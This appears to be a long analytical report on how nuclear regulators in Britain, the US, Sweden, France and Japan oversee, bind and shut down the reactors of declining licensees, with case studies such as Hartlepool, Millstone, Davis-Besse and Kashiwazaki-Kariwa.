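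ONR did not rate this inspection, saying a rating would only distract the station. It also did not rate an earlier inspection of the seawater cooling systems, which had found no major shortfalls. Withholding the ratings is harder to justify than the pause, because staff had already spent their time on the inspections and a rating would have added little to their work unless it led to enforcement. Without ratings, the public has less evidence of whether the station has improved since December.

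Suspending planned inspections for about four months was a reasonable risk because two inspectors were often on site. It would be a bad general rule, since the licensees with the most problems would face the fewest formal inspections.

### Hartlepool since the pause began

The results so far are mixed. In April ONR gave EDF more time to comply with the notice about the hydraulic oil. ONR's *Short extension to Hartlepool improvement notice* (2026) notes that the company had made progress. EDF had complied by early June. On 3 June one reactor was running, but the other had shut down again because of a fault in its steam system. An ONR official told the community meeting that Hartlepool was on the right path and that ONR needed to be confident the improvements would last.

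In July EDF extended the station's planned life by two years, to March 2030, after reviewing the condition of its boilers and reactor cores, its supply chain and its workforce, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF extends life of UK's Heysham 1 and Hartlepool* (2026). The station's attention level did not prevent the extension. During 2025/26 ONR had also accepted an updated safety case for the ageing graphite in the reactor cores, which allows the station to operate for longer. These decisions depend on the plant's physical condition, and ONR had said in 2025 that an earlier extension was unrelated to the change in attention level. But an ageing station depends more on good maintenance, which was one of the areas inspectors had marked down in December.

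EDF reported 36 incidents at Hartlepool between January 2025 and May 2026, about two a month, according to Pashby's *Thirty six incidents reported at Hartlepool nuclear power plant since 2025* (2026), which followed a freedom of information request. All but one carried the rating "without safety significance", which apparently refers to nuclear safety, because some events at the station did hurt people. On 8 October, ONR's chief nuclear inspector reported that events had risen consistently over the reporting period, and that some had harmed workers and others could have done serious harm, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026). Hartlepool remained at the highest attention level, and ONR still judged it safe to operate.

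The October report seems to cover mainly the year to March 2026, so the rise in events is weak evidence of the pause's effect. The number of events in the following year and inspectors' next rating of the station's management will be better evidence.

### Sweden and France

Sweden's regulator, the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, calls its raised level "special supervision". It placed the Ringhals plant under special supervision in 2009, after repeated failures to follow procedures, and lifted the measure in 2013. In December 2012 it did the same to the operator of the Oskarshamn plant because of weaknesses in how the company managed safety and carried out improvements. As in Britain, each decision was a judgement about the whole organisation. Both companies kept their licences.

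In September 2019 France's regulator, then called the Nuclear Safety Authority, placed the two operating reactors at Flamanville under "reinforced surveillance". EDF had struggled to control maintenance work during long outages, and inspectors had found corroded equipment and problems with the emergency diesel generators. The regulator increased its inspections and monitored EDF's recovery plan until it returned the site to normal oversight in 2022. As at Hartlepool, EDF had to repair its management while bringing two reactors back from long shutdowns, but the French regulator responded with more inspections.

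### How well raised oversight works

Raised oversight tends to last for years. Arkansas Nuclear One, Pilgrim, Ringhals and Flamanville each spent roughly three to four years at the raised level. AWE Aldermaston, where Britain makes its nuclear warheads, took about a decade to return to routine attention for safety. Parts of Sellafield, Britain's largest nuclear waste site, have been at the highest level even longer, but mainly because of old waste that will take decades to remove.

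Some sites improve without a change of licensee. ONR returned AWE Aldermaston to routine attention in 2024/25 and Devonport Royal Dockyard, which maintains Britain's nuclear submarines, the following year. At Devonport, it cited a sustained improvement in safety, stronger leadership, better internal checks and tighter control of work.

Relapse is harder to measure. ONR reported returning Springfields, a nuclear fuel factory, to routine attention in 2024/25, but the next annual report lists the site under enhanced attention for cyber security. Because ONR grades each subject separately, this may be a different problem rather than a relapse. Pilgrim closed before anyone could tell whether it would relapse.

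ONR's own measure of success is not much help because it covers the regulator's work rather than a station's safety. For 2025/26, ONR planned to agree a strategy for improving Hartlepool and to monitor the station's progress towards routine attention. It did this work and its annual report marks the commitment as complete, although Hartlepool moved to a worse attention level during the year.

A site that improves under raised oversight might have improved without it. Regulators step in when performance is unusually bad, which is partly due to chance, so the next year will often be better whatever they do. Licensees also tend to replace managers and spend more around the time the inspectors arrive. Devonport's stronger leadership may have resulted from ONR's attention, or the dockyard might have appointed the same people anyway. The regulator also decides when the problem is over, so a return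 to routine attention partly reflects its own opinion.

The same uncertainty applies when a plant does not improve. Hartlepool got worse under enhanced attention, but might have got even worse without it. Reported events can also rise because staff report more when inspectors are watching.

Researchers would need to compare similar plants that received different treatment to separate the effect of oversight from everything else. An NRC rule change in December 2015 came close to providing such a comparison. Plants with two Whites in one cornerstone received a 95002 inspection before the change, but only a 95001 after it. Researchers could compare how often the two groups had further serious findings, although the groups would be small and the NRC changed other parts of its oversight in the same years. Without such a comparison, the record shows that licensees can recover while keeping their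 licences, but not how much the extra inspection contributes.

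## Turning an operator's promises into enforceable commitments

Inspectors can find what is wrong at a plant, but the licensee has to fix it. A declining licensee often already has many improvement plans, as Hartlepool did. The regulator needs to turn some of them into commitments that somebody can check and, if necessary, enforce.

### The NRC's letters and orders

The confirmatory action letter, which every plant in Column 4 receives, is the mildest of the NRC's instruments. The licensee has no legal duty to keep the promises in it, but is legally required to tell the NRC if it understands them differently, cannot meet the schedule or has finished the work. Under the NRC's enforcement manual (2024), staff should send such a letter only when the concern is serious enough that they would probably issue an order if the licensee refused.

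A demand for information obliges the licensee to answer questions under oath, so that the NRC can decide whether to change, suspend or revoke the licence. A letter under the federal regulation 10 CFR 50.54(f) works in much the same way, and answering it is a condition of every power reactor licence. The NRC also sends these letters when it suspects no wrongdoing, as in 2012, when it sent one to every reactor licensee about the lessons of Fukushima. Staff should use a demand for information, by contrast, only when a poor answer is likely to lead to enforcement.

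Orders are legally binding. In a confirmatory order, the licensee accepts the terms in advance and waives its right to a hearing. The NRC can also impose an order without the licensee's consent. Most orders become part of the licence, and their requirements may last as long as the licence does, although the NRC can relax them for good cause.

The table compares these instruments with fines and with the main British equivalents.

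| Instrument | Legal force | When it takes effect | Right to contest it | If the licensee does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory action letter | Only the duty to report is binding | When both sides agree | No hearing, but the licensee can refuse to agree | Formal notice, demand for information or order |
| Demand for information | The licensee must answer | Answer due in 20 days, unless the NRC sets another date | No hearing | Order or other enforcement |
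| 50.54(f) letter | The licensee must answer | Answer due on the date in the letter | No hearing | Order or other enforcement |
| Confirmatory order | Binding | Often at once | The licensee gives up its hearing | Fine, further order or prosecution |
| Imposed order | Binding | After the period for requesting a hearing, or at once if safety requires it | Hearing | Fine, further order or prosecution |
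| Civil penalty (US fine) | Binding once the NRC imposes it | After the licensee has answered the proposal | Hearing | The government sues for the money |
| British improvement notice | Binding | By a deadline at least 21 days away | Appeal to a tribunal, which suspends the notice | Criminal offence |
| British direction under a licence condition | Binding | When ONR specifies | Judicial review only | Criminal offence |
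| British prosecution | Conviction and sentence | Often years after the offence | Criminal trial | The court enforces its sentence |

Under the manual, staff should use an order instead of a letter if the licensee's integrity is in doubt or if there is some likelihood that it will not keep its word. This is hard to reconcile with the NRC's practice in Column 4, where the agency need only issue a letter. Entergy's record at Pilgrim gave good reason to doubt its next promise, but the NRC still recorded the plant's recovery plan in a letter.

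A letter gives the NRC some leverage, because a plant stays in Column 4 if the licensee breaks its promises, and the NRC can turn those promises into an order. But a second negotiation or a contested order takes time, and the reactor may be running in the meantime.

### What a fine adds

The maximum civil penalty is $372,240 per violation per day. It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the October 2025 inflation figure used to adjust it, according to the NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). A violation that lasted 30 days could in theory cost an operator about $11.2 million, but staff must consult the commissioners before they propose a daily fine.

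The usual amounts are much lower. The NRC's enforcement policy (2025) starts from a base of $360,000 for a power reactor and applies 100%, 80% or 50% of it, depending on the severity of the violation. It then adjusts the result for how the licensee behaved. Suppose a licensee commits its second serious violation in two years, at the 50% level:

| | Licensee earns credit for finding the problem | Licensee earns no credit for finding it |
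|---|---|---|
| Prompt and thorough correction | No fine | $180,000 |
| Slow or incomplete correction | $180,000 | $360,000 |

This scale rewards a licensee for looking for its own faults, which declining organisations tend to stop doing. But unlike a fine, which concerns past events, an order can require repairs.

### Notices, directions and prosecution in Britain

A British improvement notice deals with one specific breach. The notice about the hydraulic oil at Hartlepool cited the licence condition on maintenance, because ONR had found that EDF had not given its staff the information they needed to work safely. ONR set a deadline of 17 April 2026 and later moved it to 29 May.

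The notice set a deadline for correcting one failing but did not cover the station's broader problems, such as staff turnover and weak management. A regulator could try to include those in a notice too, but it would have to identify the breach and describe how to fix it.

Many of the 36 standard licence conditions also allow ONR to issue directions. Under one of them, ONR can direct a licensee to shut down a plant or process. Issuing a direction is quicker than changing the licence, because the licensee has already accepted the condition that contains the power.

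ONR cannot fine a licensee itself. It has to prosecute, and a court decides on guilt and sets any fine. In October 2024 a court fined Sellafield Ltd £332,500, plus about £53,000 in costs, for cyber security failings between 2019 and 2023. A prosecution makes the facts public and can punish the worst conduct, but it is too slow to control the next year's maintenance.

### Why regulators prefer to agree terms

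An order that the licensee agrees to can take effect at once, whereas an imposed order normally has to wait for any hearing the licensee requests. To make an imposed order take effect immediately, NRC staff need a witness who can testify to why it is urgent. If the licensee challenges the urgency, the staff have five days to respond.

The licensee also knows its plant better than the regulator does and is more likely to carry out a plan it helped write. It may even agree to more than the NRC could easily impose. Many confirmatory orders come from mediation, and the NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) makes it an explicit aim of mediation to get broader corrective action than ordinary enforcement would bring.

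At Palisades, for example, a Michigan plant that Entergy then owned, a reactor operator left the controls without permission or a proper handover, and another qualified operator stepped in. Under a mediated order of January 2012, Entergy agreed to assess the safety culture of the plant's operations department and to present a case study to licensed operators at all its plants. In return, the NRC issued neither a fine nor a notice of violation, according to its *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees*.

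### What agreement costs

The parties bargain in private. The NRC normally publishes the resulting order, and avoids mediation when it could not publish one, but outsiders cannot see which demands it dropped. Another Palisades case, from 2014, concerned a security supervisor who was not properly qualified for the post. Entergy disputed the NRC's view that security staff had broken the rules wilfully. Entergy promised further corrective action and avoided a notice and a fine. The NRC secured the reforms without proving its case, but gave up a formal finding on whether the violation was deliberate.

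A licensee will also prefer terms that are easy to fulfil. After two deliberate violations by staff at Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, the plant's owner, Exelon, agreed in 2009 to provide more training and to submit an article to two professional newsletters. Exelon could easily prove that it had done these things, but that would be little evidence of how its staff behaved afterwards. However, it also promised to assess whether the training had worked.

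Terms reached through mediation can be more demanding. A later settlement with Dominion, which bought Millstone from Northeast Utilities in 2001, included a review by independent experts, according to The Day's *NRC reaches settlement with Dominion over apparent violations at Millstone*.

It is hard to tell whether mediated orders prevent further trouble. Palisades received three in a little over four years, but they concerned a control-room operator, a security supervisor and a leaking water tank, so the later cases do not show that the earlier remedies failed. The NRC also does not mediate violations that it has rated with a colour, so mediation leaves out much of the evidence that puts a plant in a worse column.

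Outsiders have little chance to argue for tougher terms. Anyone harmed by an order can request a hearing, but the NRC can limit the hearing to whether the order should stand, which favours people who think the order too strict over those who think it too weak. In 1982 the NRC ordered the company that then owned Pilgrim to improve its management. The attorney general of Massachusetts requested a hearing to argue for stronger measures, but the NRC refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Bellotti v. NRC* (1983).

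The NRC's defence of this rule is reasonable: if neighbours and campaigners could reopen every agreement, licensees would have less reason to agree, and repairs might have to wait for a hearing. Outsiders can still petition the NRC to take enforcement action, but NRC officials decide whether to act, and courts rarely review a refusal. One such petition helped to start the NRC's most ambitious use of orders against a declining licensee.

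### Millstone

Northeast Utilities ran three reactors at Millstone, in Connecticut. In August 1995 George Galatis, an engineer at the company, and the citizens' group We the People petitioned the NRC about how the company handled spent fuel at Unit 1. *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1* (Taylor, 1996) informed the commissioners about the petition and the staff's response.

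During refuelling, the company routinely moved the reactor's whole core into the cooling pool, although the plant's safety analysis assumed that it would normally move only part. If equipment failed, the pool's cooling system might not have been able to handle the extra heat. According to an NRC document from the time, the petitioners alleged that the company had knowingly violated its licence for about 20 years and had obtained changes to the licence through false statements.

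NRC investigators soon found practices that did not match the safety analysis. The company itself discovered in August 1995 that the pool's pipes lacked a half-inch hole meant to stop water from siphoning out. It had left the hole out of its instructions when it altered the pool in 1978 and 1988.

Unit 1 stopped for planned refuelling on 4 November 1995 (NRC staff paper, 1997). In December the NRC sent a 50.54(f) letter that required the company to explain, before restarting the reactor, how it would comply with its licence. The company shut Unit 2 in February 1996 and Unit 3 in March as more problems emerged. The NRC never ordered these shutdowns, but in June it moved Millstone to Category 3, the worst on the Watch List, which meant that no reactor there could restart without a vote of the commissioners.

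The problems went well beyond the fuel pool. Workers at Millstone had taken an average of 42 allegations a year to the NRC, which suggested they had little faith in the company's own system for handling concerns. A company study in January 1996 found that managers tended to punish people who raised safety issues. Internal reports had described similar problems since 1991, and the NRC had fined the company three times since 1993 for discriminating against such workers, but the problem persisted.

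The NRC then issued two orders that used outsiders to check the company's work.

The first, on 14 August 1996, was a confirmatory order that took effect immediately. An NRC press release (1996) announced that the company had agreed to hire independent engineers to verify its repairs. The engineers, whom the NRC had to approve, checked whether the company had found and corrected the differences between the plant and its approved design for selected safety systems. The NRC had already concluded that the company's internal checks were ineffective, so another internal review would not have been enough.

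The second, on 24 October, was an imposed order about the treatment of workers who raised concerns. The company had 20 days to request a hearing. The terms of the NRC's *EA-96-439* (1996) were unusually specific:

- Within 30 days, the company had to propose an independent organisation to monitor its handling of safety concerns, for the NRC to approve.
- Within 60 days, it had to submit and begin a plan for resolving workers' concerns and preventing retaliation.
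- The monitors had to report at least quarterly, to the NRC and the company at the same time.
- The monitoring had to continue until the company's performance satisfied the NRC that it had corrected the original problems.

Because the reports went to the company and the regulator at the same time, the company could not soften bad news before the regulator saw it. If a worker would not report a concern to either the company or the NRC, the monitors had to pass it on to the NRC. By January 1997 the company had hired its monitors.

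NRC staff included both orders in their restart plan for each reactor, according to an NRC paper on Unit 2 (1999). In June 1998 the commissioners voted to let Unit 3 restart, after more than two years out of service. They approved Unit 2's restart the following spring. After more than three years shut down, it began powering up on 14 May 1999, according to NEAC, Connecticut's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council. Unit 1 never ran again, and the company decided in July 1998 to close it permanently.

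The fines came late. In December 1997 the NRC proposed $2.1 million, then a record, for violations that inspectors had found from October 1995 to the end of 1996. The NRC's *EA-96-034* (1997) breaks down the total:

| Reason | Proposed fine |
|---|---|
| Failure to correct known problems | $1,000,000 |
| Poor engineering | $500,000 |
| Breaches of the plant's operating limits and equipment requirements | $500,000 |
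| Weak quality assurance | $100,000 |

The NRC said it might have proposed more if the reactors had not already been shut for so long. In 1999 the company also pleaded guilty to federal crimes, including false statements to the NRC about operator training, and agreed to pay $10 million.

The 1996 orders probably achieved more than the earlier fines because the company could not restart a reactor, and earn revenue from it, until it had met their terms. The company also faced other pressures. It had hired a new head of its nuclear business, the case had attracted national publicity, and it would have needed the commissioners' approval to restart even without the orders. Millstone is therefore good evidence that outside verification can work at a plant that is already shut, but weaker evidence that the same terms would work at one still selling electricity.

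### The letter to Commonwealth Edison

Commonwealth Edison ran twelve reactors at six stations in Illinois. Through the 1990s the NRC saw performance improve at a station and then slip, or improve at one station while it declined at another. Dresden had been on the Watch List since 1992, and in January 1997 the NRC added LaSalle and Zion.

On 27 January 1997 the NRC asked Commonwealth Edison, in a 50.54(f) letter, why the agency should be confident that the company could run six nuclear stations while sustaining improvements at each. The NRC also asked which measures the company would use to judge its own performance and what it would do if it missed them.

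Most enforcement starts from a fault at one site, and the licensee can answer by fixing that fault. Commonwealth Edison could not answer this letter by repairing Dresden, because the NRC suspected that the company lacked enough good managers and engineers for all six stations. If it moved its best people to the worst station, another might decline. The NRC also used the letter to make the company explain why it deserved the regulator's trust, without first having to prove that it didn't.

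In February, while the company was preparing its reply, operators at Zion badly mishandled a reactor shutdown. The company replied in March with commitments and performance measures, and the NRC set up a panel to follow its progress across all the stations. Late in 1997 the company brought in the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority's nuclear programme to run its own. In January 1998 it announced that it would permanently close both Zion reactors, mainly because it did not expect them to be competitive.

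The other five stations recovered. In 2000 Commonwealth Edison's parent company merged with a Pennsylvania utility to form Exelon, which became the largest nuclear operator in the country. The five stations' ten reactors were still running more than two decades later.

It is hard to say how much the letter contributed. New management and the closure of the weakest station may have mattered more, and the company had strong commercial reasons to improve as Illinois opened its electricity market to competition. The letter did give the NRC a written standard for judging the company as a whole. Its weakness was that the company chose many of the measures itself, and a licensee that does so has an incentive to choose targets it expects to meet.

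### Writing a commitment that someone can check

At Palisades in 2016, Entergy settled the case of the leaking water tank partly by agreeing to ensure that staff understood the lessons learned. Two honest people could disagree about whether Entergy had done that. The October 1996 order at Millstone left less room for dispute because it named the actions, the deadlines and the outside checker.

The next table applies the same approach to an invented plant that has 400 overdue maintenance jobs on safety equipment.

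| | Weak commitment | Strong commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Improve maintenance and reduce the backlog | Cut the number of overdue jobs on safety equipment from 400 to 100 |
| Date | As soon as practicable | 250 by 31 March and 100 by 30 June |
| Verifier | The licensee reports its own progress | Outside engineers whom the regulator has approved recount the backlog and examine 40 completed jobs |
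| Condition for release | The licensee considers the programme complete | The backlog stays at or below 100 for two more quarters, and the engineers find no serious faults in the completed jobs |
| If the licensee misses the target | The licensee revises its plan | The licensee shuts the reactor until the engineers confirm that it has met the target |

Even under the strong version, managers may reduce the backlog by reclassifying jobs as less urgent or by rushing repairs, so the engineers must examine the work as well as count it. Tired crews may also rush difficult jobs to meet a fixed date. The regulator should therefore be able to extend a deadline, as ONR did at Hartlepool, provided it publishes the reason and the new date.

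Safety culture is harder to measure. The Millstone order relied on staff surveys, investigations of alleged retaliation and audits of how managers handled concerns, but the NRC still had to use its judgement to decide when to end the monitoring. A numerical target could have done harm. If the company had promised to halve the number of complaints, managers could have met the target by frightening more workers into silence.

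## Stopping a reactor while its licence stays in force

A regulator that no longer trusts a licensee's promises can stop the reactor. The licensee keeps its safety duties but cannot sell electricity from that reactor until the regulator allows a restart.

### Four routes to a standstill

| Route | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately effective order | The regulator orders the licensee to shut the reactor, and the order applies before any hearing. | Peach Bottom, 1987 |
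| Column 5 | The NRC rates the plant's performance as unacceptable and must then order a shutdown. | None |
| Negotiated shutdown | The licensee stops the reactor by agreement or under pressure. | Davis-Besse, February 2002 |
| Refusal of restart | The reactor has already stopped, perhaps for refuelling, and the regulator keeps it shut. | Three Mile Island Unit 1, 1979 |

The routes differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. To stop a running reactor against the licensee's will, the NRC needs evidence that would hold up at a hearing. Once the reactor is shut and needs permission to restart, the licensee has to show that it is ready, and it loses money every week until it does.

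An owner that shuts down its reactors voluntarily can still need the NRC's approval to restart them. Millstone's owner shut down its reactors itself and then needed the commissioners' vote to restart them. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, had stopped all five of its licensed reactors by August 1985 without a shutdown order, and then spent years satisfying the NRC that they could run again. One of them, Browns Ferry Unit 1 in Alabama, did not restart until 2007.

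### Shutdowns of a year or more

Lochbaum (2006), in *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope*, counted 51 outages of at least a year since 1966 at 41 US reactors, almost a third of the 130 power reactors that the government had licensed by then. In more than 70% of these outages, the licensee was working through dozens or hundreds of accumulated faults. The rest followed accidents or wear in a single large component. Long shutdowns have therefore been a common result of decline, although the count does not separate those that the NRC demanded from those that licensees chose.

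Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nuclear safety campaign group whose website claimed that such outages showed no signs of stopping. The pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights objected, in *Discussion about the UCS report about "unlearned lessons"*, that nobody could say this without plotting the dates. The dates support the blog, since 25 of the 51 outages began in the 1980s and only one, at Davis-Besse, began after 2000.

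### Column 5 has stayed empty

A plant belongs in Column 5 when the NRC "lacks reasonable assurance that the licensee can or will conduct its activities" in a way that protects the public. The words "can or will" cover both a licensee that is incompetent and one that is unwilling. The NRC gives three examples in its guidance of May 2026:

- The licensee has committed several serious violations of its licence, the regulations or NRC orders.
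- The NRC has lost confidence that the licensee can keep the plant as its designers intended, for instance because of unsuitable modifications or missing design records.
- Managers have repeatedly failed to stop serious problems from coming back.

The NRC must then order a shutdown. It expects a plant to have been in Column 4 and undergone a 95003 inspection first, but does not require this.

No reactor appears to have ever been in Column 5. The NRC said in 2015 that none had, and a spokesman said the same in 2018, according to POWER's *Three U.S. Nuclear Plants Get Poor Marks from NRC*. The plants then in Column 4, Arkansas Nuclear One and Pilgrim, both later moved to Column 1, and no Column 5 case since then is known.

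This partly reflects how the NRC classifies plants. A plant bad enough for Column 5 has often shut down already, and the NRC can then oversee it under Manual Chapter 0350, its process for reactors shut down with serious problems. Davis-Besse and Fort Calhoun, in Nebraska, each spent twelve quarters in that process. Lochbaum (2015), in *Nuclear Safety Imperfection*, treats this process as equivalent to Column 5. The NRC does not, and its managers consider every quarter whether such a plant should move to Column 5 as well.

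The distinction matters because the NRC publicly states that it does not trust a licensee when it places a reactor in Column 5. Under the 0350 process, it can keep the reactor shut without declaring that distrust. Some very bad plants stood idle for years, so the empty column is poor evidence that the NRC has been lenient. But the NRC has never applied the Column 5 test to an operating plant whose owner wanted to keep it running.

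### Peach Bottom

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania immediately. About a week earlier, the NRC had learned that operators were sleeping in the control room. They had done so for at least five months, mostly on night shifts, and some supervisors had known. Operators had also played video games and read magazines on duty.

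The evidence was unusually simple because the NRC needed witnesses rather than a risk calculation, and the company could hardly argue that a sleeping operator was doing the job. The NRC acted because it could not rely on the people who would have to respond if equipment failed. No equipment had failed, and the NRC did not have to show that any was about to.

The company's first recovery plan concentrated on the plant's staff, but the NRC wanted more attention to failings at head office. In 1988 the company's top executives left, and the NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million. The company kept its licences, and Unit 2 returned to service in May 1989 and Unit 3 in December, after outages of 2.1 and 2.7 years by Lochbaum's count.

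### Three Mile Island Unit 1

Three Mile Island, also in Pennsylvania, had two reactors. Unit 1 was shut for refuelling when the core of Unit 2 partly melted on 28 March 1979. Unit 1 was undamaged, but in July the NRC ordered its owner to keep it shut until the commissioners had decided, after a public hearing, whether the company could run it safely.

The hearing kept growing. In 1981 the NRC's judges reopened the question of training after learning that operators had cheated in their licensing examinations. That year, workers also found corrosion in thousands of steam generator tubes. In 1984 the company that had operated the plant pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over leak tests falsified at Unit 2 before the accident. The commissioners voted four to one in May 1985 to allow a restart, but court challenges delayed it until October. By then the reactor had been out of service for 6.6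 years, including the original refuelling.

The cheating and the falsified tests were good reasons to doubt the company, and they might never have been examined so thoroughly in a hearing if the plant had been running. But the suspension had no clear end. The NRC had listed repairs and training that the company could complete, but it had also questioned the managers' competence and integrity, and nobody had agreed how to test those. Each new discovery could therefore prolong the shutdown. After restarting, Unit 1 ran until 2019, when a later owner closed it because it was losing money.

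### The order for Davis-Besse

The NRC drafted an order to stop the running reactor at Davis-Besse, then settled for a compromise. The lid of the reactor vessel is a steel dome about 18 feet across and 6 inches thick. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, pass through it and hold the machinery for the control rods. The vessel's cooling water contains boric acid, which can corrode the steel if the water leaks.

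In 2001 cracked nozzles were found at Oconee, in South Carolina. A nozzle that cracks most of the way round can shoot out of the reactor's lid and leave a hole through which cooling water escapes. In August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for the refuelling planned for the end of March 2002.

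The NRC had good reason to suspect a leak. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had nozzles that were cracked and leaking, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. In mid-September NRC staff concluded that the plant would violate four of the five safety principles they were using if it ran past December without an inspection.

The plant's operating limits forbade any leak of this kind, but GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) explains that NRC staff thought they needed direct evidence of one before they could order a shutdown on that ground. Nobody could get that evidence without shutting down the reactor. The staff therefore based their draft order on a potentially hazardous condition and sent it to the commissioners on 21 November.

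About a week later, the NRC told FirstEnergy about the draft and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to run the reactor 7°F cooler, to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed, and to shut down by 16 February. The NRC accepted within days. One NRC official described the measures to GAO as "window dressing". NRC staff thought the dedicated operator would reduce the risk, but learned after approving the delay that FirstEnergy had planned to give the task to someone with other duties.

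NRC staff had also estimated the risk of the delay:

| Step in the calculation | NRC estimate |
|---|---|
| A nozzle fails and opens a medium-sized leak | 1 in 50 per year |
| Such a leak damages the reactor core | 1 in 370 |
| Increase in core damage frequency | 1 in 18,500 per year |
| Added chance of core damage over the seven extra weeks | About 1 in 200,000 |

The third figure is the product of the first two, about 5.4 in 100,000 a year. An increase of that size is Yellow on the colour scale for inspection findings. It was also more than five times the level at which the NRC would normally refuse a permanent change to a licence. The seven-week figure looks slightly low, since scaling the annual figure to seven weeks gives about 1 in 140,000, but it was still ten times the limit in the NRC's guidance on relaxing a plant's operating limits.

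NRC officials replied that the delay was short and that they had accepted higher risks at other plants. They later disputed using the seven-week figure, although it appears in the explanation they sent to FirstEnergy a year after the decision. GAO's consultants thought the true risk was higher, because the calculation ignored corrosion. They also thought the estimate's margin of error was probably so wide that it had little value.

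### What workers found

The reactor shut down on 16 February 2002. On 7 March workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple in its lid. Boric acid had eaten through the structural steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the reactor's cooling water. The lining was not designed to withstand the water's pressure, and it had bulged and begun to crack. If it had burst and the backup cooling systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

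FirstEnergy later estimated that the leak responsible was about 0.025 gallons a minute. The plant's limits allowed forty times as much leakage from unidentified sources, so routine monitoring of total leakage was unlikely to reveal it.

### The dispute over FirstEnergy's costs

In December 2002, the NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency from within, concluded that the delay was driven "in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the company. The Inspector General also found that the NRC had informally begun to require absolute proof of danger before shutting a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance of safety should have been enough.

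The five commissioners rejected most of this. Their rebuttal, which the NRC (2003) published in January, made four main arguments:

- The staff agreed unanimously that no significant safety concern ruled out running until 16 February.
- The original request had always allowed a later inspection if the licensee could justify one, and the draft order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy could not.
- The cracks in the nozzles were within the range that staff had predicted.
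- It was unfair to judge the decision by corrosion that the staff did not know about.

The commissioners conceded that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's proposals.

GAO could not determine the NRC staff's motive. It found nothing in the agency's files to support or refute the NRC's position, partly because staff had not documented important meetings, including the one at which they accepted the delay. FirstEnergy's costs clearly influenced the choice of date, since the company wanted to avoid a separate shutdown and nobody claimed that waiting would make the reactor safer. It remains unproven whether NRC staff put those costs ahead of safety or considered them only after deciding that the risk was acceptable.

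The NRC is right about the cracks, but its point covers only the risk its staff had analysed. They had assessed how likely a nozzle was to break off, but the more serious damage was to the lid around it. French regulators had worried about leaks of this kind for years, and NRC staff had recognised in an internal memo in 1994 that a cracked nozzle could corrode the lid.

FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC by claiming that earlier inspections had covered parts of the lid that its engineers had been unable to inspect. The agency's top staff official said in 2005 that the NRC would have shut the plant immediately if it had known about the leak. Being misled partly excuses the staff, but they relied on the company's account of its own inspections to decide whether it needed to do another. A firm deadline would have avoided that dependence.

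GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance for deciding when to shut a plant, but the NRC disagreed. For Davis-Besse, the NRC had used its guidance on licence amendments, which did not explain how to weigh the five safety principles or what to do if a plant failed to meet some of them.

### Two years shut, and the penalties

After workers found the cavity, the NRC put Davis-Besse under the 0350 process. FirstEnergy now had to show that the plant was fit to restart, and the NRC no longer had to prove that it was unsafe. In August 2002 the NRC told the company that it could not restart the plant until it had repaired its system for finding and correcting problems. Inspectors had approved that system in March 2001, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process*.

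FirstEnergy replaced the lid, improved other safety systems and changed many of its managers. Nuclear Engineering International reported at the time that the company hoped to restart in April 2003. The NRC did not agree to a restart until March 2004. The extra year suggests that replacing the damaged lid was not enough to restart the reactor.

The penalties came after the restart:

| Date | Penalty | Reason |
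|---|---|---|
| April 2005 | $5.45 million NRC fine | $5 million for running the plant from May 2000 without finding and stopping the leak, and $450,000 for other violations, including inaccurate information |
| January 2006 | $28 million agreement with federal prosecutors | False statements to the NRC in support of the delay |

The NRC's $5.45 million fine for the reactor vessel head violations at Davis-Besse was the largest it had ever proposed (NRC, *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations*, 2005). Under a 2006 agreement, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary avoided trial but admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the regulator. It agreed to pay more than $23 million in fines and to spend $4.3 million on community projects. The financial penalty reflected the revenue the company had gained from the delay, according to the Department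 of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006).

FirstEnergy could not recover either penalty from its customers, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). The two penalties together came to just under 4% of the company's annual income of $878 million, a figure from The Vindicator's *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine*. The NRC also barred one engineer from nuclear work for five years, and juries later convicted two of the three people charged in 2006.

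The shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $600 million in repairs and replacement electricity, far more than the penalties. As at Millstone, the lost income was probably a stronger reason to reform than the fines.

### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, also owns Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity. The plant's seven reactors had all been idle for years when, on 14 April 2021, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel there. The ban stopped TEPCO from loading fuel into a reactor, so it could not start one.

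The reason for the ban was poor security. In September 2020 an employee had used a colleague's identity card to enter a control room. Intruder detection equipment had also failed in several places, and TEPCO's substitute measures were inadequate. The ban was narrow, since TEPCO kept its permits and could still maintain the plant and prepare it for operation.

The regulator said it would lift the ban once it could expect TEPCO to keep improving without special supervision. In May 2023 it concluded that some problems remained. It lifted the ban on 27 December 2023, after also reconsidering whether TEPCO was fit to run a nuclear plant.

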